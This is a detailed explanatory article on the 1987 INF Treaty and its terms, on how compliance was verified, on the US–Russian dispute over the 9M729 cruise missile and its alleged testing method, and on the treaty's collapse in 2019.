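# The 9M729 Cruise Missile Dispute and the Collapse of the INF Treaty

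## What did the INF Treaty ban, and how was it checked?

President Ronald Reagan and General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never build such missiles again. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, four of its successor states (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) continued as active parties.

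In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it. The two governments argued for five more years, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The right to inspect each other's missile sites had lapsed in 2001, so neither side could use it to check the other's claims. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face a similar difficulty, because much of what it would limit happens inside other countries' buildings.

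### The missiles in Europe

In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three nuclear warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives its range as 4,000 km. From bases inside the Soviet Union, it could hit most NATO members, though not the United States or Canada.

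The SS-20 replaced older Soviet missiles that could also reach Western Europe, so the fear had less to do with its targets than with how NATO would respond to an attack. Rose Gottemoeller explains the reasoning in *Looking Back*, an essay written twenty years after the signing. NATO had no missile in Europe of the same range or accuracy. If the Soviet Union attacked with SS-20s, the alliance could reply with short-range weapons that would not reach Soviet territory, or it could call on the long-range forces of the United States and risk a Soviet strike on American cities. European governments doubted that an American president would take that risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, the question at the time was whether Washington would "trade New York for Bonn". If Moscow doubted it too, the SS-20 might be enough to intimidate European governments without being fired.

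NATO answered in December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The United States would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries from 1983, while negotiating with the Soviet Union to limit missiles of this kind. Each missile would carry a single nuclear warhead, and West Germany would host all the Pershings. The allies believed that the Soviet Union would not give up the SS-20 unless it faced a comparable threat. Many Europeans opposed the new missiles, and nearly three million people joined protests across the continent in October 1983.

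By then Reagan had proposed the "zero option" of November 1981, under which NATO would cancel its deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its two older intermediate-range missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5. Few experts thought the Soviet Union could accept. According to Gottemoeller, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who came up with the idea, also expected Moscow to refuse. It did, because it would have had to give up missiles already in the field to stop a deployment that had not begun. Soviet negotiators left the talks in late 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. They came back in 1985, and in June 1987 Gorbachev proposed a worldwide ban that amounted to the zero option with shorter-range missiles added.

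A ban on the whole category also made the treaty easier to check, as Gottemoeller points out, because even one missile was a violation. With a ceiling, inspectors would have had to keep an accurate count of the other side's missiles.

### The scope of the ban

Article VI barred both parties from producing or flight-testing the missiles and from producing launchers for them, and Article I added a general duty not to have them. The treaty text (Reagan Library copy, 1987) divides the missiles into a "shorter-range" class, from 500 to 1,000 km, and an "intermediate-range" class, above 1,000 and up to 5,500 km. The two classes had different deadlines for destruction, but both were permanently banned.

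Three definitions in the treaty matter for the later dispute:

- A cruise missile is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, as an aircraft does. A ballistic missile, by contrast, follows the path of a thrown object for most of the way.
- A launcher is either a fixed installation or a mobile land vehicle that carries the missile, raises it and fires it.
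- The range capability of a new cruise missile is the greatest distance it can cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the earth's surface from launch to impact.

The definition of range capability set a different test for cruise missiles than for ballistic ones. For a new ballistic missile, the treaty counted the longest range to which its owner had tested it. For a cruise missile it counted what the missile could do. A cruise missile with the fuel and engine to fly 2,000 km was therefore illegal on a land launcher even if its owner had stopped every test at 400 km. (Readers who look up the clause should know that the Reagan Library's copy of Article VII misprints the upper limit as 500 km at one point. The copy at the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, has the correct 5,500.)

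During ratification in the spring of 1988, the two sides clarified that the ban covered missiles with nuclear, conventional or "exotic" warheads, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The ban was this wide because an observer cannot tell from a distance which kind of warhead a missile carries. Despite its name, the treaty limited means of delivery and left the warheads themselves alone. Its protocol on elimination allowed each side to remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before a missile was destroyed and reuse them in other weapons.

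The treaty also applied only to land-based missiles. Ships, submarines and aircraft could carry missiles of any range. Earlier in the talks, the Soviet Union had tried and failed to include American sea-launched cruise missiles and some aircraft. A missile's legality could therefore depend entirely on what launched it. The treaty abolished the American ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, but Tomahawks at sea remained legal. So that both sides could keep developing sea- and air-based missiles, Article VII let them test these on land from a fixed test launcher. This provision became central to the American case against Russia.

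Under Article VII, if one ground-launched missile had a banned range, every missile of that type also counted as banned. Once a launcher had contained or fired a particular type of ground-launched missile, all launchers of the same type counted as launchers of that missile. A party therefore could not keep a prohibited system by modifying some units or loading the launchers with something else. If the 9M729 was found to have a banned range, the ban would cover all missiles of its type and every launcher of the type that carried it.

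### The missiles destroyed

The parties had 18 months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest. By the final deadline of 1 June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American.

The Soviet total included 718 SS-12s and 654 SS-20s, the two largest groups, according to an official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. It also included 80 SSC-X-4s, a ground-launched cruise missile that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. American inspectors watched each elimination. The Soviet Union blew up the last two SS-20s on 12 May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia where, according to American officials, Russia later tested the 9M729.

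The Soviet Union resented giving up 239 SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned by name. According to NTI, the Soviets held that nobody had ever tested the SS-23 to 500 km and that it was listed only because the United States had insisted. The parties thus settled the hardest question of range by naming missiles they already owned, but they had only the general definition for any missile built later.

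### Three ways of checking

National technical means are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites and the interception of test signals. Earlier US-Soviet arms agreements had relied on them almost exclusively. Article XII confirmed that each party would use them and barred the other from interfering with them or hiding things from them, apart from the ordinary cover that troops use at their bases. Satellites could photograph a launcher in the open but not the inside of a missile.

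The treaty's main innovation was on-site inspection, under Article XI. Each party could send inspectors to the other's territory to count missiles, watch their destruction and make a limited number of short-notice visits each year to sites listed in the treaty documents. Each could also keep a resident team at the gates of one factory, known as portal monitoring. The Americans monitored the Votkinsk plant in Russia, where workers had assembled the SS-20, and the Soviets monitored a former Pershing plant at Magna, Utah. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, counted 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the other side over the life of the inspection system.

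Article XIII set up the Special Verification Commission as a standing forum for talks between the parties. If either asked for a meeting, the other had to attend, and they were to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and agree on improvements. The article provided no judge, vote or penalty, so the commission could settle only what both sides were willing to settle. It settled a good deal in its early years. The US State Department's International Information Programs counted 26 meetings by 2001, and the first of them dealt mainly with the practical rules for inspections, which the parties later amended 16 times.

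Each side declared to the other where its missiles and launchers were and updated this data every six months, so inspectors could compare it with what they found.

### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration, but Article XI allowed short-notice inspections and portal monitoring for only 13 years after entry into force, until roughly a decade after the last missile was eliminated. Both governments let the inspections end on schedule on 31 May 2001. The ban therefore remained in force after the strongest means of checking it had expired, as the treaty provided.

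Officials from the United States and the four successor states met in Moscow on 21 May to mark the end of inspections and signed a declaration that future negotiators would "undoubtedly" draw on the experience, as the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reported. An American team stayed on at Votkinsk, but under START, a separate treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. From June 2001, the only tools left under the INF Treaty were national technical means and the commission. American intelligence later dated the start of work on the 9M729 to the mid-2000s, a few years after the inspections stopped.

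Article XV also allowed a party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and state what those events were. The withdrawing party alone judged whether the events met this standard, and it did not need anyone's consent or a finding by the commission that the other side had cheated.

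### Dates of the dispute

The outline up to 2019 comes from the Congressional Research Service, and the last entry comes from Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025).

- 2008: Russia begins flight tests of a new cruise missile, according to American officials, who do not yet know that it is meant for launch from land.
- 2013: The United States raises its concerns with Russia in May.
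- 2014: In July the State Department publicly charges Russia with violating the treaty, and Russia rejects the charge.
- 2017: An American general confirms in March that Russia has deployed the missile. In November the United States makes public its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledges that the missile exists but maintains that its range is legal.
- 2018: President Donald Trump announces on 20 October that the United States will leave the treaty. On 4 December his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, gives Russia 60 days to return to compliance.
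- 2019: On 2 February the United States suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice, and Russia suspends its own participation. The treaty ends on 2 August.
- 2025: On 4 August Russia drops its declared limits on where it deploys missiles of this range. Ukrainian officials say that Russian forces began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine on 21 August.

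## How did the United States say Russia got round the test rules?

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not explain publicly how Russia had done so until late November 2018. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, then told reporters that Russia had flown the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Either kind of flight could look lawful to an outside observer, but together they gave Russia a land-based missile that could fly to banned ranges.

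### The charge

Russia began developing the missile in secret, "probably by the mid-2000s", according to Coats's opening statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, published by the Director's office. Russia gave the job to Novator, a design bureau then working on several similar cruise missiles. Flight tests started in the late 2000s. Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then flew "the same missile" less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. By 2015 it had completed a full test programme that used both launchers.

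A long flight from a fixed launcher can show that the engine and guidance work over the whole distance, and a short flight from a truck can show that the truck launches the missile properly. Russia could therefore test the complete weapon without firing it from a truck to a banned range.

The U.S. State Department disclosed the location the following year in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), its annual review of how states keep their arms agreements. The developers installed a fixed launcher for the 9M729 on a test pad at Kapustin Yar, in a part of the range where Russia had previously tested missiles that the treaty allowed. The mobile launcher also fired from Kapustin Yar, as did the launchers of the Iskander, a truck-mounted short-range missile system whose cruise missile Novator was developing in parallel. Coats and the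 department both thought Russia had probably counted on the Iskander tests as cover. A foreign analyst who saw a truck at Kapustin Yar send a cruise missile a few hundred kilometres could easily have mistaken it for an Iskander.

Coats presented an intelligence assessment without publishing flight dates, tracking data or pictures. He also did not explain how the agencies knew that the missile on the truck was the same type as the one tested from the fixed launcher, although the charge depends on it. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, later wrote that the American case rested partly on a claim to have tracked launches from both the truck and the fixed launcher. Russia maintained that no 9M729 had flown 500 km, but *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), a discussion on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, pointed out that Russia's January 2019 briefing on the missile did not address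 the flights from the fixed launcher.

### The exemption for fixed test launchers

Article VII(11) let both sides test naval and air-launched missiles from land. Without this exception, a naval missile fired from a concrete pad could have legally counted as ground-launched.

In the Reagan Library text, a cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if it met five conditions:

- it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode";
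- the launch took place at a test site;
- the launcher was fixed and on land;
- the launcher served only for tests;
- an observer could distinguish the launcher from those for ground-launched cruise missiles.

Satellites can help check most of the conditions on this list. They can show where a launcher stands, whether it moves and whether it looks like the army's launchers. They cannot show whether the first condition is met, because that depends on what the owner plans to do with the missile.

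If Coats was right that Russia had developed the 9M729 for use on land from the beginning, the missile never met the exemption's first condition. In that case, even the long flights from the pad were illegal, because Article VI banned flight-testing such a missile from any launcher. The U.S. State Department also read the rule as allowing flights beyond 500 km only if the missile "is not being developed for ground-based use".

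The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) put the breach later, saying the missile would violate the treaty once Russia placed it on a road-mobile launcher, because it had already flown to longer ranges. That would be correct for a missile that began as a naval weapon and was then moved ashore, since its early flights would have met all five conditions. The missile that Coats described breached the treaty on its first long flight, although no outsider could have proved it at the time.

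The fixed launcher therefore gave Russia no legal defence, but it seems to have hidden the purpose of the tests for some years. Russia began testing the missile in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, testified that the United States did not determine until late 2011 that the missile was ground-launched, as Fieldhouse (2016) reported in *INF Treaty Impasse*. She also told Congress that there was no sign of a violation in 2008. The Congressional Research Service took Coats's timeline as confirmation that the United States had spotted suspicious activity as early as that year, but Coats had only said when Russia started testing.

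### How the treaty counted range, types and launchers

Under Article VII(4), a new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test, while a new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. The rule for cruise missiles was stricter but harder to apply. A cruise missile tracked for 450 km may have come down with most of its fuel unburnt, so the test shows only that it can fly at least 450 km.

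The long flights from the pad mattered to the American case because without them the United States would have had to infer the missile's range from its size, engine and fuel. The treaty did not require such flights for a breach.

Article VII(2) extended the ban from one missile to its whole type. According to Fieldhouse, this was meant to avoid disputes about differences within a type, such as range or intended use.

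Two more paragraphs did the same for launchers. Under Article VII(7), once a launcher had been tested with a ground-launched missile, all launchers of its type counted as tested for launching such missiles. This rule alone did not make a launcher illegal, since the treaty allowed trucks that fired missiles with a range of 400 km. Article VII(8) mattered more, because once a launcher had contained or fired a particular missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of that missile.

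Russia therefore had much to lose if the 9M729 used the same truck as the Iskander's legal missiles, because Article VII(8) would then have banned every Iskander launcher of that model. The paragraph also covered the fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar, which became a banned launcher once it had fired a ground-launched missile of banned range, even if Russia used it only for tests.

The U.S. State Department reduced all this to four questions about any suspect missile: whether it is ground-launched, whether it fits the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, whether it delivers a weapon, and whether its range capability is between 500 and 5,500 km. The second and third were easy to answer for the 9M729, an unmanned winged missile that Russia tested for the army. The dispute was over the first and fourth, the launcher and the range.

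### A worked example

Suppose that a country builds a new cruise missile, which we can call the X, and that foreign satellites and radars pick up two flights. In March an X leaves a fixed launcher at a test site and flies 1,500 km. In April an X leaves a truck at the same site and flies 400 km. (The missile, dates and distances are invented.)

Neither flight, seen alone, shows a violation. The March flight looks like a test of a naval missile, which Article VII(11) permits. In the April flight, a ground-launched missile stayed below 500 km, which is also legal unless the missile could have gone further.

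The position changes if the observer can establish that both missiles were of the same type:

1. The April launch shows that the X is a missile for use on land. Article VII(11) does not cover such a missile, so the March flight loses its protection.
2. The March flight shows that the X can cover at least 1,500 km. Under Article VII(4) this is a minimum for its range capability, and the short flight in April does not reduce it.
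3. A ground-launched missile with a range capability above 1,000 km and up to 5,500 km is an intermediate-range missile under Article II.
4. Under Article VII(2), every ground-launched X is now an intermediate-range missile, including those that have never flown.
5. Under Article VII(8), every truck of the April model is a launcher of intermediate-range missiles.
6. Articles IV and VI forbid the country to possess, produce or flight-test the X, or to possess or produce its launchers. It must get rid of them all.

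The order of the flights makes no difference. Nor does the country's reason for stopping at 400 km in April.

The country might reply that these were two different missiles, and that the pad fired a naval missile, Y, while the truck fired X, which looks much the same but carries less fuel. If this is true, both flights were lawful, and nothing in Article VII connects them. The case therefore depends on whether the two missiles were the same, and on how much a designer must change a missile before it becomes a different type. The treaty identified existing missiles by name, but none of the fifteen numbered definitions in Article II defines "type". Coats said that both kinds of 9M729 test used "the same missile".

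### A charge with few details, 2014 to 2016

None of this reasoning was public when the State Department first accused Russia. The department's 2014 compliance report contained one sentence of substance, which stated that Russia was in violation of its obligations "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a ground-launched cruise missile of banned range, or to possess or produce launchers for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), published the next day, noted that the department had identified neither the weapon nor the date of the violation. Still, the department uses the word "violation" only when it has reached a decision, and calls open cases "compliance concerns". *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* (Reif, 2015) reported that the department had already raised its worries about Russia in earlier, classified editions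 of the report.

Outside analysts at FAS suspected that the missile was the R-500 (also called the 9M728), which is carried by the Iskander-K, a version of the Iskander launcher that holds two cruise missiles. Russia had test-fired the R-500 at Kapustin Yar in May 2007, and published estimates of its range ran from about 500 km to 2,000 km. FAS gave two possible reasons why, if this was the missile, the United States had waited until 2014 to accuse Russia. The intelligence agencies may have argued for years about what the missile could do, or its early flights may have stayed under 500 km and a later one gone farther.

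Gottemoeller rejected that theory, saying in December 2014 that the missile was not the Iskander and telling the Russian news agency Interfax in June 2015 that it was not the R-500.

Reif described a different explanation from Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces who was then affiliated with Stanford University. Podvig suggested that Russia had been developing a long-range missile for ships and had at some point fired it from a mobile launcher. This would still have been a violation, because Article VII(11) exempts only launches from fixed launchers, but it would have been a "technicality", with no new land-based missile involved. The 2015 compliance report seemed to Podvig to support the idea, because the State Department had added two paragraphs to its legal analysis, on Articles VII(7) and VII(8), which both concern launchers.

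The theory explained the department's new interest in launchers, and it fitted Russia's work on the Kalibr, a family of naval cruise missiles that includes long-range models. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless thought it "imperfect", because American officials had consistently described the missile as ground-launched. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, raised another objection on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2015). Lewis identified the missile as the 9M729 two years before Washington named it, and thought it probably looked identical from outside to the 3M14, a Kalibr missile. Lewis did not think this likeness made the breach a technicality. The treaty had required the United States to destroy its ground-launched Tomahawks even though they were closely related to the naval version, and the 9M729 had an army designation and its own launcher.

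American officials tried to end the speculation without naming the missile. Two of them privately gave a list of excluded explanations to Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. As Kristensen set it out in December 2015, the violation was not:

- the R-500 cruise missile of the Iskander-K;
- the RS-26, a road-mobile ballistic missile;
- a sea-launched cruise missile fired from a ground launcher;
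- an air-launched cruise missile fired from a ground launcher;
- a technical mistake;
- one or two test slips.

The same month, Gottemoeller (2015) told two House subcommittees in *Statement for the Record* that the violation was not "a technicality, a one-off event, or a case of mistaken identity". She directly rejected Podvig's theory but gave no evidence that an outsider could check.

Podvig was nonetheless looking at the right part of the treaty, because Coats's later account also involved fixed launchers, mobile launchers and Article VII(11). Podvig had imagined Russia testing a lawful naval missile from a mobile launcher that the treaty prohibited, whereas Coats described a prohibited ground-launched missile tested from a fixed launcher that was lawful for naval missiles.

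Some official statements from 2015 are hard to reconcile with what Coats said three years later. In September, according to Fieldhouse, Gottemoeller spoke of a missile that Russia had "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system to these ranges". In December Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, testified that Russia had "tested this ground-based system well into the ranges covered by the INF Treaty". Most listeners would have pictured a truck firing a missile further than 500 km. McKeon's words fit the later account if "ground-based system" describes the missile, whichever launcher it flew from. Gottemoeller's are harder to fit, because "as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" seems to describe the tests themselves. The difference has no legal effect under Article VII(4), but it may have affected how convincing the charge sounded, since anyone who learned in 2018 that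 the truck flights had all been short could reasonably have felt that the accusation was weaker than it had first seemed.

The 2015 report had also stated for the first time that all missiles of the type, and all launchers of the type used to launch them, were banned. It still did not identify the missile or give the number or location of the tests. Neither did the 2016 edition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S.: Russian INF Treaty Breach Persists* (2016) noted.

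### The details, 2017 to 2019

The State Department's 2017 report was the first to describe the evidence. According to Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017), the department listed what it had already told Russia in private: Russia's designation for the mobile launcher's chassis, the companies that developed and made the missile and launcher, and the history of the tests, including their coordinates and Russia's attempts to "obfuscate" the programme. It also stated that the missile was distinct from the R-500 and the RS-26. The wording suggested that the launcher was different from the Iskander's too, in which case Article VII(8) would not have applied to the ordinary Iskander trucks.

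Readers learned from this what kinds of information Russia had received, but the published text left out the details, including the chassis designation and the coordinates. The Trump administration did make two company names public when it put Novator and another firm, Titan, on a US export-control list for their part in the missile's development. Washington released the name 9M729 in late 2017, and the department then included it in the 2018 report.

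In November 2018, Coats described the two kinds of flight that Russia had allegedly used to disguise its tests. Earlier public reports contained the accusation but no explanation of how the disguise was supposed to have worked.

The State Department gave its longest account in the 2019 report, which it sent to Congress on 15 April. It released a shorter version that month. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) reports that the full text did not come out until 22 August, twenty days after the treaty had ended. The new material included the test pad at Kapustin Yar and a plain statement that Russia had been careful to keep flights from the mobile launcher below 500 km. The department added that a cruise missile could violate the treaty without flying further than that from a mobile launcher. This cleared up the ambiguity of 2015 and brought the public charge into line with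 Article VII(4).

The department acknowledged that the 9M729 shared features with both the Iskander's 9M728 and the Kalibr, a resemblance that had fed the early theories, but called the missile "clearly a separate and distinguishable weapon". It did not list the differences. As evidence of the test programme, it cited Novator's general director, who had mentioned successful tests of the 9M729 and several other missiles at an anniversary ceremony for Kapustin Yar in March 2017. The director did not describe the missile's capabilities, so the remark confirms that Russia tested it but does not establish its range.

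Finally, the department suggested a motive. It traced Russian dissatisfaction with the treaty back to October 2004, when Defence Minister Sergey Ivanov told the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, that Russia wanted to leave. Starting in 2007, Russia made approaches about a joint withdrawal, which the United States turned down. Russia then proposed extending the ban to other countries, without success. According to the department, Russia then planned a secret violation. The motive has some legal relevance because the exemption in Article VII(11) depended on what Russia meant to do with the missile. Ivanov's complaints are evidence that Russia wanted land-based missiles of this range, but they don't show that the missile on the test pad was one of them. For that claim, the department relied on intelligence that it kept classified.

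## What did Russia answer, and what did it accuse the United States of?

Russian officials at first refused to accept that the missile described in the US accusation existed. After Washington published the name 9M729 in November 2017, they acknowledged the missile but argued that it could not fly 500 km. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target missiles, armed drones and the launchers at its missile defence sites in Europe. The complaint about the launchers was the most serious. The treaty's wording did not support it, but some American experts thought Russia had good reason to worry.

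### From denial to a range of 480 km

When American diplomats raised the matter in 2013, Russia told them that it had investigated and considered the case closed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two governments met again in September 2014, two months after the United States made its charge public. The Russian delegation denied any violation, complained that the Americans had offered no details, and accused the United States of violations of its own. For the next three years, Russia would not acknowledge that the missile existed.

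Washington's secrecy made this position easier to hold. American officials believed they had told Moscow more than enough to identify the missile, but they made almost none of that information public, so outsiders could not tell whether Russia was evading a clear question or had not received one.

On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, an official on the US National Security Council, named the 9M729 in a speech at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Russia was keeping to the treaty and would discuss the dispute, but it condemned American ultimatums and pressure, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged the missile, and the ministry has since maintained that it had "never hidden" the 9M729. This claim has some basis, because the director of Novator had mentioned successful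 tests of the missile eight months earlier. Until Ford's speech, however, Russia had not accepted that this was the missile the Americans meant.

From then on, the ministry maintained that Russia had neither designed nor tested the 9M729 for the banned range. The denial about design matters more legally. Under the treaty, a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly, so the 9M729 could have been illegal even if Russia had told the truth about every test.

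On 26 November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called the American claims "fabrications" and described the missile as an upgrade of one in the Iskander-M system. He told reporters that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km. He also complained that Washington had supplied no objective data on the alleged tests, according to *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

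### The display of 23 January 2019

Ten days before Pompeo's deadline ran out, the Russian Defence and Foreign Ministries invited foreign military attachés and journalists to Patriot Park, an exhibition ground at Kubinka, outside Moscow. According to a Defence Ministry release in Polygon Journal's *Russian Defence Ministry briefs military attaches with presentation of 9M729 missile*, the visitors saw a launcher in its firing position and two containers used to transport and launch the missiles, one for the 9M729 and one for the older 9M728. The ministry also showed a cutaway drawing in which the two missiles had almost identical engines, fuel tanks and fuel systems.

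The missile was not visible. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* described the launcher as armed with four missiles. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, thought it was unclear whether the launcher or the container held a missile.

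Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, commander of Russia's missile troops and artillery, explained how the two missiles differed. The table lists the Russian claims, most of which appear in *Russian MoD details 9M729 GLCM* (Fediushko, 2019).

| | 9M728 | 9M729 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 490 km | 480 km |
| Length of container | – | 53 cm longer |
| Booster, engine and fuel load | – | Same as 9M728 |
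| Warhead | – | Heavier and more powerful |
| Guidance | – | New and more accurate |
| Missiles on each launcher | Two | Four |

A longer cruise missile usually has room for more fuel, so the extra length needed an explanation. Matveyevsky said the two missiles had the same diameter, so a larger warhead and additional equipment could only fit in a longer body, as Interfax's *Missile 9M729 features more powerful warhead, higher precision* reported. He said the new missile carried more weight on the same fuel and so flew slightly less far than the old one. He also said the factory delivered it in a sealed container and troops could not refuel or rearm it in the field, which addressed the suspicion that a unit might add fuel later.

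Russia's account is consistent, but outsiders had to take each step on trust. Matveyevsky cited the Zapad 2017 exercise as confirmation of the 480 km range, probably meaning the flight that Ryabkov had dated to that September, but only Russia knew how much fuel the missile had left at the end. The comparison with the older 9M728 also depended on that missile's range, which Russia put at 490 km and some outside estimates put as high as 2,000 km.

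Russia's description of the launcher carried a legal risk. TASS quoted Matveyevsky as calling it "a special configuration" made for the 9M729, because the longer missile did not fit the existing Iskander-M vehicle. If the missile had a banned range, its launchers were banned too, and the two governments would have had to decide whether the four-missile and two-missile trucks were the same type.

Russia's Defence Ministry announced that the military attachés of the United States, Britain, France and Germany had declined to attend the event, as had NATO and European Union officials, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Presses Claim In Cold War Missile-Pact Dispute*. American officials regarded the event as a publicity exercise. Ryabkov told those present that some people in the United States did not want Russia to have a chance to disprove the charge, because that would end the matter. The German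 foreign minister, Heiko Maas, who was in Washington that day, thought that seeing a single missile would not be enough and that Russia had been unwilling to be fully transparent.

### The claim about past tests

Matveyevsky also made a claim that bore directly on the American evidence. All the surface-to-surface missiles that Russia had tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, he told the audience, had flown less than the treaty's limit. (He was plainly leaving out intercontinental missiles.)

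Pavel Podvig, the researcher who had earlier suspected that a naval missile had prompted the charge, thought Matveyevsky had directly contradicted the American account. If every test at Kapustin Yar had stayed under 500 km, the long flights Coats described could not have happened.

Podvig looked for ways both governments might be telling the truth. Russia must have tested its naval Kalibr missiles somewhere, and the table on Matveyevsky's slide left naval missiles out. Matveyevsky could have been speaking only of the army's missiles, although the Russian term he used can cover naval ones too. This did not reconcile the two accounts, because Coats had accused Russia of testing the 9M729 from the pad, not a Kalibr. Podvig also considered whether the long flights had taken place at another test range. He first thought this unlikely and then ruled it out, since Coats had placed both kinds of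 test at the same site. The Russian slides gave coordinates at that site, which Podvig guessed had come from the Americans.

Podvig concluded that Washington should state exactly where the Russian claim was false. It could say that some flights from that site had gone further than 500 km, or that the long flights had happened elsewhere and Russia knew it. He did not expect it to do either. He thought American officials would insist, wrongly in his view, that Russia had presented nothing new.

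In its April 2019 compliance report, the State Department said the fixed launcher was on a test pad at Kapustin Yar. In July it dismissed the display as "completely controlled" by Russia and repeated that Russia had already tested the missile to banned ranges, according to Topychkanov and Davis. Unless Matveyevsky's wording excluded tests from the pad, one of the two governments was giving a false account of the same tests. Neither published the tracking data an outsider would need to tell which.

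### The American reply to the display

Andrea Thompson, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, had met Ryabkov in Geneva on 15 January and turned down an offer to view the missile. On 24 January, the day after the display, she explained why to defence reporters in Washington. According to Seapower's *Russian Missile System Deployments Jeopardize U.S. Commitment to INF Treaty*, she said the Russians had acknowledged in Geneva that they had deployed the 9M729, but that a "static display" would give no evidence of its range. Military Times' *With days to go before deadline, nuclear treaty seems doomed* (2019) reported that she compared viewing the display to being asked to work out a car's top speed without driving it.

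Thompson was right that Russia's display at Kubinka could not establish the missile's range. A cruise missile's range depends mainly on its fuel, engine and weight, and visitors could not measure any of these through the wall of a container. Her comparison with a car is less convincing as an argument against every kind of examination. A mechanic who could open the car, measure the tank and study the engine would learn a good deal about how far it could travel, but Russia did not offer that kind of access at Kubinka.

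Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control in the Obama White House, saw the display as a sign that American pressure was working. In a little over a year, Russia had gone from not acknowledging the missile to publishing its measurements.

### Target missiles

Russia's oldest complaint was about the missiles the United States fired as targets in missile defence tests. Some used engines from the Minuteman II, a retired intercontinental missile, and one of them, the Hera, flew about 1,000 km. Russia argued that these targets had the same characteristics as the intermediate-range missiles the treaty banned. Russian officials also claimed that some might contain guidance parts from the Pershing, which the treaty had abolished.

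The treaty dealt with this case in some detail. It banned ballistic missiles that delivered weapons, and Article VII(12) separately allowed each party to use existing rocket stages in "booster systems" for research. The Reagan Library copy sets these conditions:

- the stages had to differ from those of the missiles that the treaty listed for destruction;
- the booster could serve only to test objects other than itself;
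- each party could have no more than 35 launchers for such boosters;
- the launchers had to be fixed, above ground and at launch sites named in the treaty documents.

Each side also had to announce a launch at least ten days ahead. The United States told Russia in 2001 that the Hera was a booster system of this kind. In December 2014 Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the treaty expressly allowed using older stages for research, including as targets. The United States had never put a warhead on a target missile. Any Pershing guidance parts were also legal, since the treaty let each side reuse them.

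The treaty did not list the Minuteman II for destruction, and targets exist to test interceptors, so the exemption fits. Russia's objection that targets resembled banned missiles was accurate but had little legal force, because the exemption covered boosters that "might otherwise be considered" banned missiles. However, Article VII(12) put the research launch sites outside the inspection system, even while that system was running, so in this respect the two sides had to rely on each other's word.

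### Armed drones

Russia's complaint about American armed drones relied on the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies on aerodynamic lift. Some of the drones had ranges that fell within the banned range, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said they fully met the definition.

McKeon answered that drones were "two-way, reusable systems" and that the treaty did not restrict them. The Congressional Research Service added that a cruise missile needs a separate launcher and destroys itself when it delivers its warhead, while a drone takes off like an aircraft, releases a weapon and returns to land. It also suggested that a drone might not count as "unmanned", since a pilot controls it from the ground.

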